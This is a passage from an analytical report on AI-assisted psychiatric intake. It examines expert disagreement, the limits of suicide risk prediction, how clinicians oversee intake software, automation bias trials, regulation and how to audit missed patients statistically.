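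Two experts agree more easily when they have the same material. In reliability studies for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, two clinicians attended the same interview, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. The Safe-Psych psychiatrists read identical notes, so they also could not ask different questions and get different answers.

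Doctors often disagree even when they have identical material. Boberg and colleagues gave nine written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of the cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Two doctors with the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement did not differ significantly between psychiatrists and residents, or by years of experience. Written cases don't test how well a doctor interviews, so clinicians may well improve with experience in ways the study didn't measure. But the study gives no reason to think that a senior reviewer would settle disputed cases more consistently.

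Doctors disagreed more on some cases than on others. For typical presentations of bipolar disorder and depression, 94% and 88% of doctors chose the researchers' reference diagnosis. For the three schizophrenia cases, only 37%, 43% and 54% did. If software settles the typical cases and escalates the others, clinicians will be less reliable on the cases they receive than they are on average. The software may be even less reliable on those cases, so the second premise could be true, but only a comparison on the same cases can show this.

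### Predicting suicide

Escalation at intake often depends on suicide risk rather than diagnosis, and experts predict suicide poorly. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. In a summary for other psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro write that hundreds of characteristics predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but each only slightly better than random guessing.

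Clinicians can object that they never rely on a single risk factor. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, therefore also discuss a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies that combined several factors, and one by Woodford and colleagues of clinicians' own predictions. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, analysed 53 studies of machine learning models and found the models no better than traditional risk scales. The machine learning figures below come from the cohort studies in that review.

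| Prediction | Outcome | Share of later cases rated high-risk | Share of high-risk patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined risk factors | Suicide, over about five years | 56% | 5.5% |
| Clinicians' judgement | Self-harm after hospital discharge | about 30% | about 20% |
| Machine learning | Suicide | 45% | 6% |
| Machine learning | Self-harm treated in hospital | 46% | 17% |

These studies cover different patients and periods, so they can't show whether clinicians or models predict better. But they don't support the idea that a clinician will recognise the patients in danger whom the software has missed.

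Teismann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how rare suicide is. In one study they describe, people who reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who reported none. Even so, 99.7% of the people with near-daily thoughts did not die by suicide over the study period. Predictions for the next few days, which matter most in triage, are even harder. Teismann and colleagues calculate that among recently discharged psychiatric inpatients, a high-risk rating would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide within a year, and about 660 for each correct prediction within a week.

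Rarity explains the false alarms, but not why clinicians rated about 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk. Teismann and colleagues also give reasons for such misses. More than half of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, the thoughts can change quickly, and 11–17% of people who have attempted suicide report neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. A clinician who phones a patient after an alert faces the same difficulties.

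In a self-harm guideline quoted by Teismann and colleagues, NICE tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who is treated or discharged. Clinicians can still ask about suicidal thoughts and act on the answers. A patient who says they have a plan for tonight needs help even if no one can estimate their probability of dying.

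### "High risk" as a training label

Developers often need to label past cases, and "high risk" is an obvious label. If it records a clinician's rating, the software learns to imitate that rating, including its errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients later harm themselves, and clinicians do about as well as in the table. They rate 150 patients high-risk, including 30 of the 100. Software that reproduces these ratings perfectly would score 100% for sensitivity and specificity when tested against the ratings, but it would miss 70 of the 100 patients who later harm themselves.

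If the label instead records who later died, it leaves out patients who were in acute danger but got help in time. A model trained on this label may learn to rate such patients as safe because treatment worked. It may also give high risk scores to people with lasting risk factors, such as an old suicide attempt, even if they are currently well.

A clinician also can't tell from a "high risk" label what to do. One patient may need someone to remove the pills from the house, and another may need a change of medication. A developer could separately label what the patient disclosed, how recent it was, whether there was a plan, and what help the patient needed and how soon. Clinicians will disagree about some of these labels too, but a reviewer can check each one against the conversation.

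### When clinicians define the right answer

*Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025) compared three GPT-4 models from 2023 and 2024 with two nurse practitioners on 22 short descriptions of young people in crisis, such as a 17-year-old who hears whispers but is still doing well at school. The models and the nurse practitioners each judged the patient's risk, the urgency of an evaluation and the need for hospital admission. Agreement between clinicians and models (kappa) was 0.78 for risk, 0.76 for urgency and 0.77 for admission. The abstract reports four unnecessary admissions and no missed ones, but the discussion's counts for individual models add up to six unnecessary admissions.

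These kappas are much higher than those for depression in the DSM-5 field trials, but the task was far easier because each description, drafted by ChatGPT and revised by clinicians on the research team, contained all the relevant information. The kappas were also weighted, so a one-point disagreement on the three-point scales counted as partial agreement.

The finding of no missed admissions is based on few cases. The models recommended admission in about 27% of their responses, and some of those recommendations were unnecessary, so at most about six of the 22 patients needed admission. Detecting all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as a little over 50%.

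Thotapalli and colleagues excluded one description because the clinicians reviewing it disagreed significantly about its content and presentation. This is a normal way to build a clean test, but it removes the kind of case that escalation is meant for, so the result measures how well software matches experts when the experts agree.

A test like this can't support the second premise either. If the nurse practitioners' answers are correct by definition, no model can outperform them. If a model flagged a danger they had overlooked, the test would count it as another false positive. To find out which is more reliable, researchers need a standard independent of both, and Thotapalli and colleagues acknowledge that the study used no real patients.

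### What an expert can do without predicting better

Escalation may still help, because a clinician can do more than rate the software's conversation with the patient. The clinician can examine the patient, call relatives and build trust, and the patient may then disclose something they kept from the software. The low kappas come mostly from single interviews or written cases, so they may underestimate how well an expert judges with more time and other sources of information.

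Contact with a clinician can also be treatment. Teismann and colleagues cite an initial study in which suicidal thoughts decreased more in patients who described in their own words how their crisis had developed than in patients who got a standard risk assessment. An interview in which the patient gives such an account usually takes about ten minutes. Spittal and colleagues list cognitive behavioural therapy, brief follow-up contacts and safety planning among the measures that reduce repeated self-harm, and none of these requires predicting who will self-harm again.

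A named clinician also takes responsibility for what happens next. They can check whether the patient went to the appointment and change the plan if things get worse. According to Teismann and colleagues, the law typically requires clinicians to assess the patient carefully and act reasonably on what they could have known, not to predict suicide.

The threshold formula can include these benefits if e stands for the share of harm that escalation prevents, instead of the share of patients a reviewer recognises. Suppose a clinician can't predict at all who is in danger, but gives every escalated patient a safety plan, which prevents 20% of the harm. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a review, escalation is worthwhile above a probability of 1 / (0.2 × 200), or 2.5%.

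The argument can therefore use a different second premise, that an expert can provide help the software can't and that this help reduces harm on average. The argument would then depend on how well the help works, which nobody should take for granted, given the results of the trial of outreach programmes described earlier. Most of the evidence that Spittal and colleagues cite concerns people who have come to hospital after self-harm, and it may not apply to someone who gets an unexpected call after filling in a form.

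If help works without prediction, a service also has to explain why it offers that help to only some patients. Spittal and colleagues would offer an assessment and follow-up care to everyone treated in hospital for self-harm. A service with 10,000 intakes probably can't do that for every patient, so it has to choose whom to help. Teismann and colleagues describe an approach based on severity, which is judged by how intense and controllable the patient's suicidal thoughts are now, whether there is a plan, and how close the patient is to acting on it. The software can ask about these things without having to predict what the patient will do.

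### Choosing a reference standard

Researchers who count a system's misses have to decide who needed an expert. There are four main candidates:

| Reference standard | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|
| One clinician | The software settled a case that this clinician would have escalated |
| A panel | The software settled a case that most of the panel would have escalated |
| A later outcome | A patient who was not escalated later attempted suicide or came to some other specified harm |
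| Need for action | A patient needed help at the time that only an expert could give, and was not escalated |

Whether the software missed a case can depend on the standard used to judge it. In one hypothetical, the software books a routine appointment for the earlier patient who felt calmer, had sorted out their paperwork and was giving away the cat. One psychiatrist reads the conversation as a recovery and sees no miss. Two members of a panel of three would have phoned the same day, so by majority it is a miss. A year later the patient is alive and unharmed, so by outcome it is not a miss. But if a phone call would have revealed a store of pills that the patient's sister could have taken away, the patient needed action and the software missed that need.

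A single clinician is the cheapest standard, but the same system might score differently against a different clinician. A panel reduces this problem if its members make different errors. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. But if each is right only 43% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right in 40%. This can happen with unusual patients. In one of the schizophrenia cases from Boberg and colleagues, more doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder (41%) than schizophrenia (37%), so a larger panel would have become more certain of a diagnosis that the researchers considered wrong. A panel's report should therefore include how its members voted, because a patient the experts disagree about may be a good candidate for escalation.

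A later outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but serious outcomes are rare. At the rates that Teismann and colleagues use, about 48 of 10,000 recently discharged inpatients would die by suicide within a year, and six in the first week. Over a year, many events have causes that nobody could have found at intake, such as a later bereavement. If clinicians help the escalated patients, the good outcomes also make the escalations look unnecessary.

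Need for action should be the main standard because it best fits the purpose of escalation. It covers patients with psychosis or dangerous alcohol withdrawal as well as those who are suicidal, and a patient who came through a crisis alone still counts as missed. Later outcomes should be used to check for serious harm that the experts overlooked. Experts still have to judge the need, preferably as a panel that has talked to the patient and has not seen the software's decision. They also have to agree beforehand on what counts as action and how soon it must happen. Otherwise, a clinic with few staff could lower its number of misses by expecting less of itself.

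Little is known about how well psychiatrists would agree on whether a patient needs action. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, but that design is hard to use here. If the first clinician finds that a patient is in danger, they have to help at once, which changes the patient's need before the second interview. Showing both clinicians the same recording avoids this, but then neither can ask a question that the other would have missed.

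## What human oversight requires in psychiatry

Even a clinician with excellent judgement can correct a mistake only if it reaches them in time and with enough information to recognise it. How a service divides the work between software and clinicians determines which mistakes meet those conditions.

### Three arrangements

A clinician can approve every output before it takes effect, see only the cases that the software escalates, or audit a sample of cases afterwards. The three arrangements catch different errors:

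| Error | Approves every output | Sees only escalated cases | Audits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary contains a false statement | Caught if the clinician checks the transcript | Caught only in escalated cases | Caught only in sampled cases, perhaps too late |
| The software rates a patient in danger as safe | Caught if the transcript shows the danger | Not caught | Caught only in sampled cases, perhaps too late |
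| The danger never came up in the conversation | Caught only if the clinician notices the gap and asks the patient | Caught only if the case was escalated for another reason | Rarely caught |
| The software repeats the same mistake with many patients | Hard to see one case at a time | Caught only if those cases are escalated | Caught if the sample is large enough |

In the earlier cohort of 10,000 intakes, the software raised 680 alerts and missed ten patients who needed an expert. At 15 minutes per case, clinicians would need 2,500 hours to approve every output, compared with 170 hours to review only the alerts. Auditing a random 5% of the cases without an alert would add about 117 hours and have a 60% chance of including none of the ten missed patients. An audit is therefore better at finding a repeated mistake, such as missed disclosures in one language, than at finding individual patients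 who were missed.

Clinicians can also give approval while the patient is still chatting. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Mo doesn't handle high-risk conversations, and how many patients it can serve depends on how many doctors are available.

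### Four conditions

None of these arrangements works unless the reviewer has enough information, time, competence and authority to overrule the software.

The reviewer needs the transcript, a record of what the software did not ask, and a way to ask the patient more questions. The reviewer also needs time to read this material, and it is easy to overestimate how much time they have. In the Boston study of AMIE, Google's medical interviewer, physicians received the transcript and a summary before each visit. Brodeur and colleagues report that in 16 of 60 completed surveys, the physician had not had a chance to look at either. Those physicians still saw the patient, so the harm was probably small, but a psychiatrist who sees only the file provides no oversight if they don't read it.

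Competence includes knowing both psychiatry and how the software tends to fail. Authority means the reviewer can change the patient's route without asking a manager. In psychiatry, reviewers must be able to lower a patient's urgency as well as raise it. Raising it risks wasting an hour, but a clinician who lowers it may have to defend that decision at an inquest. Unless the service protects reasoned decisions to lower urgency, reviewers will tend to leave every alert in place.

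### Automation bias

Reviewers can meet all four conditions and still accept a wrong output, a tendency known as automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

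*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Around 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

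Blinded reviewers gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). With sound advice, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% with flawed advice. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the effect in those cases was about twice as large as these average differences.

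However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice. A physician in the flawed group who ignored ChatGPT would still have lacked the correct recommendations that the other group received, so some of the difference may come from missing help rather than from automation bias. A third group without any recommendations would have separated these two effects.

A warning can reduce the harm from a model's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But researchers had planted the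 errors, so the other models were not particularly likely to share them. The rating may still be green if all the models make the same mistake about a patient.

Citations that seem to support a wrong AI answer can make physicians more likely to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

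The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the citation more generously. Chanda and colleagues therefore can't show how much the citations changed anyone's mind. Still, the result complicates the advice to put the patient's words next to the software's interpretation. A quotation taken out of context can make a wrong interpretation look well founded, so the reviewer should also see the surrounding exchange, preferably before the interpretation.

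Experience reduces the bias toward accepting an AI's suggestions but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

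Bias can be much rarer in other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one 38 times (7%) and a wrong answer to a correct one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

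The evidence closest to psychiatry concerns autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software suggested it and 40% of the time when the software was wrong. Their confidence did not match the software's accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether psychiatrists would overrule intake software when they could call the patient.

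### Guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a physician approves every output. Their system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), takes the patient's history but gives no diagnosis or personal recommendation until a physician authorises it.

One part of the software conducts the interview, first broadly and then with questions that test its list of possible diagnoses. Another part checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary. At the end, the software summarises the conversation for the patient and invites corrections. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a draft message to the patient. A physician sees the transcript, note and draft side by side. They can edit the note and draft, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

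Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

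| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

These results make g-AMIE look like a better interviewer than the humans, but the humans were doing an unfamiliar job without training. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, and many in the study found it hard not to. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against treating the comparison as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

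Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the saving is a rough estimate. A psychiatrist who has to call the patient back would save less. g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

The review added little. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent raters approved of the physician's decision in half of the cases. In 43% they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 7% that there was too little information. Part of the reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were often already right, which left more room for harm than for improvement. The reviewers also had no special training, and in interviews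 they said they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 in other settings, in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone. A physician's approval makes someone accountable for the decision, but a service can't assume it also improves the decision.

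In the later Boston study, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw their doctor. The physicians who watched the chats live never stopped one, but they commented on three. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third, the physician corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. Watching a whole chat saves a physician no time. Because the physicians watched live, Brodeur and colleagues do not show whether delayed review would be safe in a real clinic.

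Delayed review suits advice that can wait. If a patient types at midnight that they plan to take an overdose, a note in a physician's queue for the morning isn't enough. A psychiatric version of g-AMIE would need a separate, immediate route to a clinician.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a psychiatrist reads in an intake summary that a patient has had low mood for six weeks since a separation, sleeps badly, works full time and would like talking therapy. All of this is true, but the software left out the patient's statement that they had kept their late father's tablets "just in case".

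If the summary wrongly stated that the patient had no tablets at home, the psychiatrist could check the statement against the transcript. If it instead left out access to means of suicide, they would have to notice the omission and then search the entire conversation. If the software never asked, the transcript wouldn't contain the answer either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, and the completeness of a summary is especially hard to verify.

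 The same review also cites evidence that written explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

An omission can also distort the reasoning that follows it. In one note, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. That reasoning makes sense to a reader who has only the note. Vedadi and colleagues found that physicians consistently corrected invented details, which g-AMIE produced about as often as the human interviewers misremembered things. But g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs on the scenario checklists, and physicians accepted its message in 93% of cases. The checklists were deliberately broad, and a good clinician would not ask about everything on them, so these figures don't show how many of the gaps mattered.

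Well-written text may make omissions harder to notice because it seems complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (Roca, Zangri and colleagues, 2026) recommends presenting outputs as drafts and requiring clinicians to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. It presents a product of this kind and has no trial data. Confirmation works only for statements on the page, so a clinician can confirm every sentence of the summary about the separation without learning about the tablets. A better form would leave the suicide field empty and require the reviewer to copy in the patient's own answer. The reviewer would then have to look for the answer and would discover if there was none.

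### What is particular to psychiatry

A transcript doesn't show how a patient looks, moves or speaks, which matters more in psychiatry than in treating a sore throat. A patient may type "I'm fine" after a ten-minute silence, while crying or while drunk, and the transcript will look the same. Someone with mania may talk so fast that nobody can interrupt, yet send short, orderly messages. A psychiatrist who reads only the transcript is missing the same evidence that the software is missing, so their approval doesn't make up for it. Psychiatrists need to be able to call or see the patient, and the service should require them to do so for some patients, such as those who may be psychotic.

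Guarded patients cause a similar problem. If a patient has deflected a question about suicide, a reviewer sees the same deflection and can help only by asking again, perhaps after building some trust. Patients may also not say at first why they have come. In the Boston study, which excluded mental health complaints, two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their record, and one of the two had a mental health concern. A service therefore can't rely on the stated reason for a visit to keep psychiatric patients away from software that nobody has tested on them.

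Psychiatric escalation can also lead to measures that the patient doesn't want, such as a police visit (as in the Sona study) or detention in hospital. A patient may then lose their liberty because of a false alarm and avoid services afterwards. Software should not be the basis for such a decision. In England, the doctors who recommend detention under the Mental Health Act must have examined the patient personally. That examination protects the patient only if the doctor forms an independent view. A doctor who arrives knowing that the software rated the patient "high risk" may interpret agitation as confirmation, although an unexpected visit would agitate many people. It would be safer to give the doctor the patient's statements first and the rating later, if at all.

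### Current practice and law

Few mental health chatbots in published studies have had continuous human oversight. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 11 countries. It names seven systems with some human involvement during use, and most of the other studies reported no monitoring. The level of involvement varied widely among the seven. Clinicians supervised every response from Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. For ComPeer, the researchers only stayed in contact with participants.

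Most of these chatbots offered support or therapy rather than intake, and commercial products may have unpublished safeguards. The studies also provide little evidence of how well the oversight works in a crisis, because five of them excluded people for having suicidal thoughts. No study defined adverse events, and only two had a formal process for recording them. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that clinicians could review every message in a large service, and suggest using classifiers to select conversations for human review. Clinicians would then not see the patients whom the classifiers miss.

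The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs for each case, which is the condition a busy clinic is most likely to neglect. Whether an intake tool counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

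In November 2025, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed generative AI for mental health. According to a May 2026 review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the committee emphasised monitoring after release, definitions of adverse events specific to AI, and a route to a human in a crisis. Its advice doesn't bind the FDA, which the review describes as still considering its approach. Several states have passed their own laws. Illinois, for example, barred therapists in 2025 from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval.

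These rules don't specify how far a clinician may rely on software. Roca and colleagues note that clinicians generally remain responsible for clinical decisions, but ask what counts as reasonable reliance and how clinicians should document the software's role. Without answers, a service could make a psychiatrist legally responsible for 60 approvals an hour, which is too many for anyone to make carefully.

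### Patients' views and consent

A psychiatrist at the Kingston clinic confirmed every recommendation the software made for patients. *Perceptions and insights* (Knyahnytskyi, Eadie et al., 2025) analysed anonymous comments from 45 of the 101 participants. Many welcomed the software because it got them care sooner, and one had finally received the right help and medication after 37 years. Others wanted a human to monitor the system or to handle diagnosis and prescriptions. One worried that it could "miss that 'gut' feeling" and overlook anyone who doesn't fit the usual pattern.

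One participant believed that the AI had diagnosed them with depression when their real problem was ADHD. The software did not make diagnoses, and a psychiatrist had reviewed its recommendation. But patients saw only the recommended care and its urgency, not the reasons. The complaint may still point to an error, since a human reviewer can also overlook ADHD. The comments can't show how common these views were, because the survey was optional and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

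Patients should know before they start that a clinician may contact them, what could trigger this, and who else might become involved. A service should ask separately for permission to phone the patient, contact a relative, or send the police, and explain when it may act without permission because someone's life is in danger. A patient who doesn't accept these terms should be able to have the intake with a person instead.

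Such a notice might discourage patients from disclosing suicidal thoughts, but it might also make them more likely to answer the phone. In the earlier example of 50 patients with suicidal thoughts, 80% disclosed them, clinicians reached 42% of those whom the software flagged, and about 15 got an assessment. If a clear notice lowers disclosure to 70% but lets patients choose a time for the call, which raises the contact rate to 60%, about 19 get an assessment. At 70% disclosure, more patients get an assessment with the notice than without it if clinicians reach more than 48% of those flagged.

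These rates are invented, but a service could measure the effect on disclosure by randomly assigning patients to different notices. A trial would need about 4,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in disclosure from 13%, the rate in the first phase of the Sona study, to 11%. It would show how many fewer patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, but not which patients stayed silent. The notice might do little harm if those patients had only passing thoughts, but if they were the patients closest to suicide, it could do more harm than good even if clinicians assessed more patients in total. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell which is true, because these patients have chosen not to say how much danger they are in.

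## How an escalation policy can be evaluated

A service cannot simply count its misses, partly because some patients stay silent and partly because clinicians usually assess only the patients whom the software escalates. In the cohort of 10,000 intakes from the discussion of thresholds, clinicians review 680 alerts and find 190 patients who need an expert. Ten more patients who need one are among the 9,320 without an alert, whom nobody assesses. From its own records, the service would calculate a sensitivity of 100% (190 of 190), but the true figure is 95% (190 of 200).

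Statisticians call this verification bias, and machine learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In the cohort, specificity would come out at 0%, because every patient who clinicians found didn't need an expert was a false alarm. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

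The bias can also make worse software look better. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until the software sends only 150 alerts, of which 100 are genuine. The share of genuine alerts rises from 28% to 67%, and the sensitivity calculated from the service's records stays at 100%, but the number of misses rises from 10 to 100.

Complaints, hospital admissions or deaths later reveal some misses, but the records don't show a miss when the patient gets help elsewhere or recovers alone. The Sona study had the same limitation, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not quantify how many disclosures the classifier had missed.

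### Auditing patients without an alert

To estimate how many patients it missed, a service has to assess some of those it didn't escalate. Suppose clinicians assess a random 500 of the 9,320 and find one who needed an expert. At that rate, there would be about 19 misses among all 9,320, so the estimated sensitivity is 190 / (190 + 19), or 91%.

This estimate is very uncertain. One miss in 500 audited patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), which would mean 103 misses and a sensitivity of 65%. The patient in the audit could also be the only miss, in which case the sensitivity would be over 99%.

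An audit of this size will often find no misses at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no miss in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so the upper 95% limit is:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

After 500 audits without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 56 misses in this cohort. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 audits without a miss. The cohort would then have at most about nine misses, and sensitivity would be at least 95%. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 audits take 750 hours, more than four times as long as reviewing all the alerts.

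The same reasoning applies to tests on written cases. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models correctly classified all 12 of the most urgent cases. The rule of three is slightly off for so few cases, and the exact upper limit on the miss rate is 22%, so a model that misses one emergency in five could have had the same result.

A service can estimate its misses more precisely from the same number of audits if it samples more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose the 932 patients with scores just below the threshold include eight of the ten misses. Clinicians audit 200 of these patients and 300 of the other 8,388. Each audited patient near the threshold then represents 932 / 200 = 4.7 patients, and each of the others represents 28. If clinicians find two misses, both near the threshold, the estimated total is 2 × 4.7, or about nine.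 Without weighting for the different sampling rates, two misses in 500 audits would give an estimate of 37. With this split, 500 audits are about as precise as 1,000 audits chosen at random.

However, the method can lose precision when the software is confidently wrong. If eight of the ten misses had very low scores, like the patient who was giving away the cat, this audit would be less precise than a simple random one of the same size. A service that stopped auditing low scorers would never find these patients, so every patient needs some chance of selection. Weighting also can't make up for a lack of cases, since a single miss found among the low scorers would add 28 to the estimate. The simulation study on verification bias concludes that the usual statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, which is normal for a service that works well.

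The auditor has to talk to the patient to find dangers that never came up in the conversation. Some patients won't answer, and if clinicians reach only 300 of the 500, verification bias returns in the audit. It would help to tell all patients at intake that clinicians will call some of them at random, and to call within a few days, when finding a missed patient can still help them.

### An audit of a Parkinson's chatbot

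Few developers publish such audits, but Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) did in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*. They examined all 2,035 conversations that users had with jAImes, a German information chatbot, in its first 129 days. Afterwards, a separate language model rated every conversation and flagged 212 for review. A first reviewer assessed these and the conversations that had drawn negative user feedback, 224 in total, and passed 45 on to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical failures.

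The neurologists also read a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the model had rated "good", and found critical errors in four (4%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Applied to all 1,803, that interval gives 29 to 177 conversations with critical errors. Lange and colleagues warn against adding these errors to the five from the flagged conversations, because the two samples come from different pools. But even the lower bound of 29 is several times the five found in flagged conversations, so most of the critical errors were probably in conversations that nobody would have read without the audit.

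All four errors concerned medication, such as a recommendation of memantine for Parkinson's dementia. The audit found no missed suicidal thoughts, but by the rule of three, finding none in 100 conversations is compatible with a rate of 3%, or 54 of the "good" conversations. In three flagged conversations, users expressed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responded inadequately. In one, it offered no crisis contacts. Nobody could help these users afterwards, because they had used the chatbot anonymously and the review started only after the 129 days. An intake service knows who its patients are, so it could audit every week and act on what it finds.

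The chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that runs it are among the authors, but the two neurologists had no ties to either. Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

### Measures that include the workload

Even an accurate count of misses means little without the number of cases clinicians had to review. In the cohort, the software settles 9,320 cases and gets 9,310 of them right, or 99.9%. Software that escalated every patient would do even better by this measure, since it would settle no cases and so make no errors. Similarly, the precision formula in the question-selection benchmark by Gui and colleagues gives 100% to an interviewer that recovers nothing.

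Overall accuracy has the opposite flaw, because it can favor software that escalates too few patients. Software that escalated nobody would be correct for 98% of the cohort, compared with 95% for the software that finds 190 of the 200 patients in need. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models had an overall accuracy of 89% on 50 vignettes, half of which required emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on those vignettes, but a program that escalated everyone in the cohort would score 2%.

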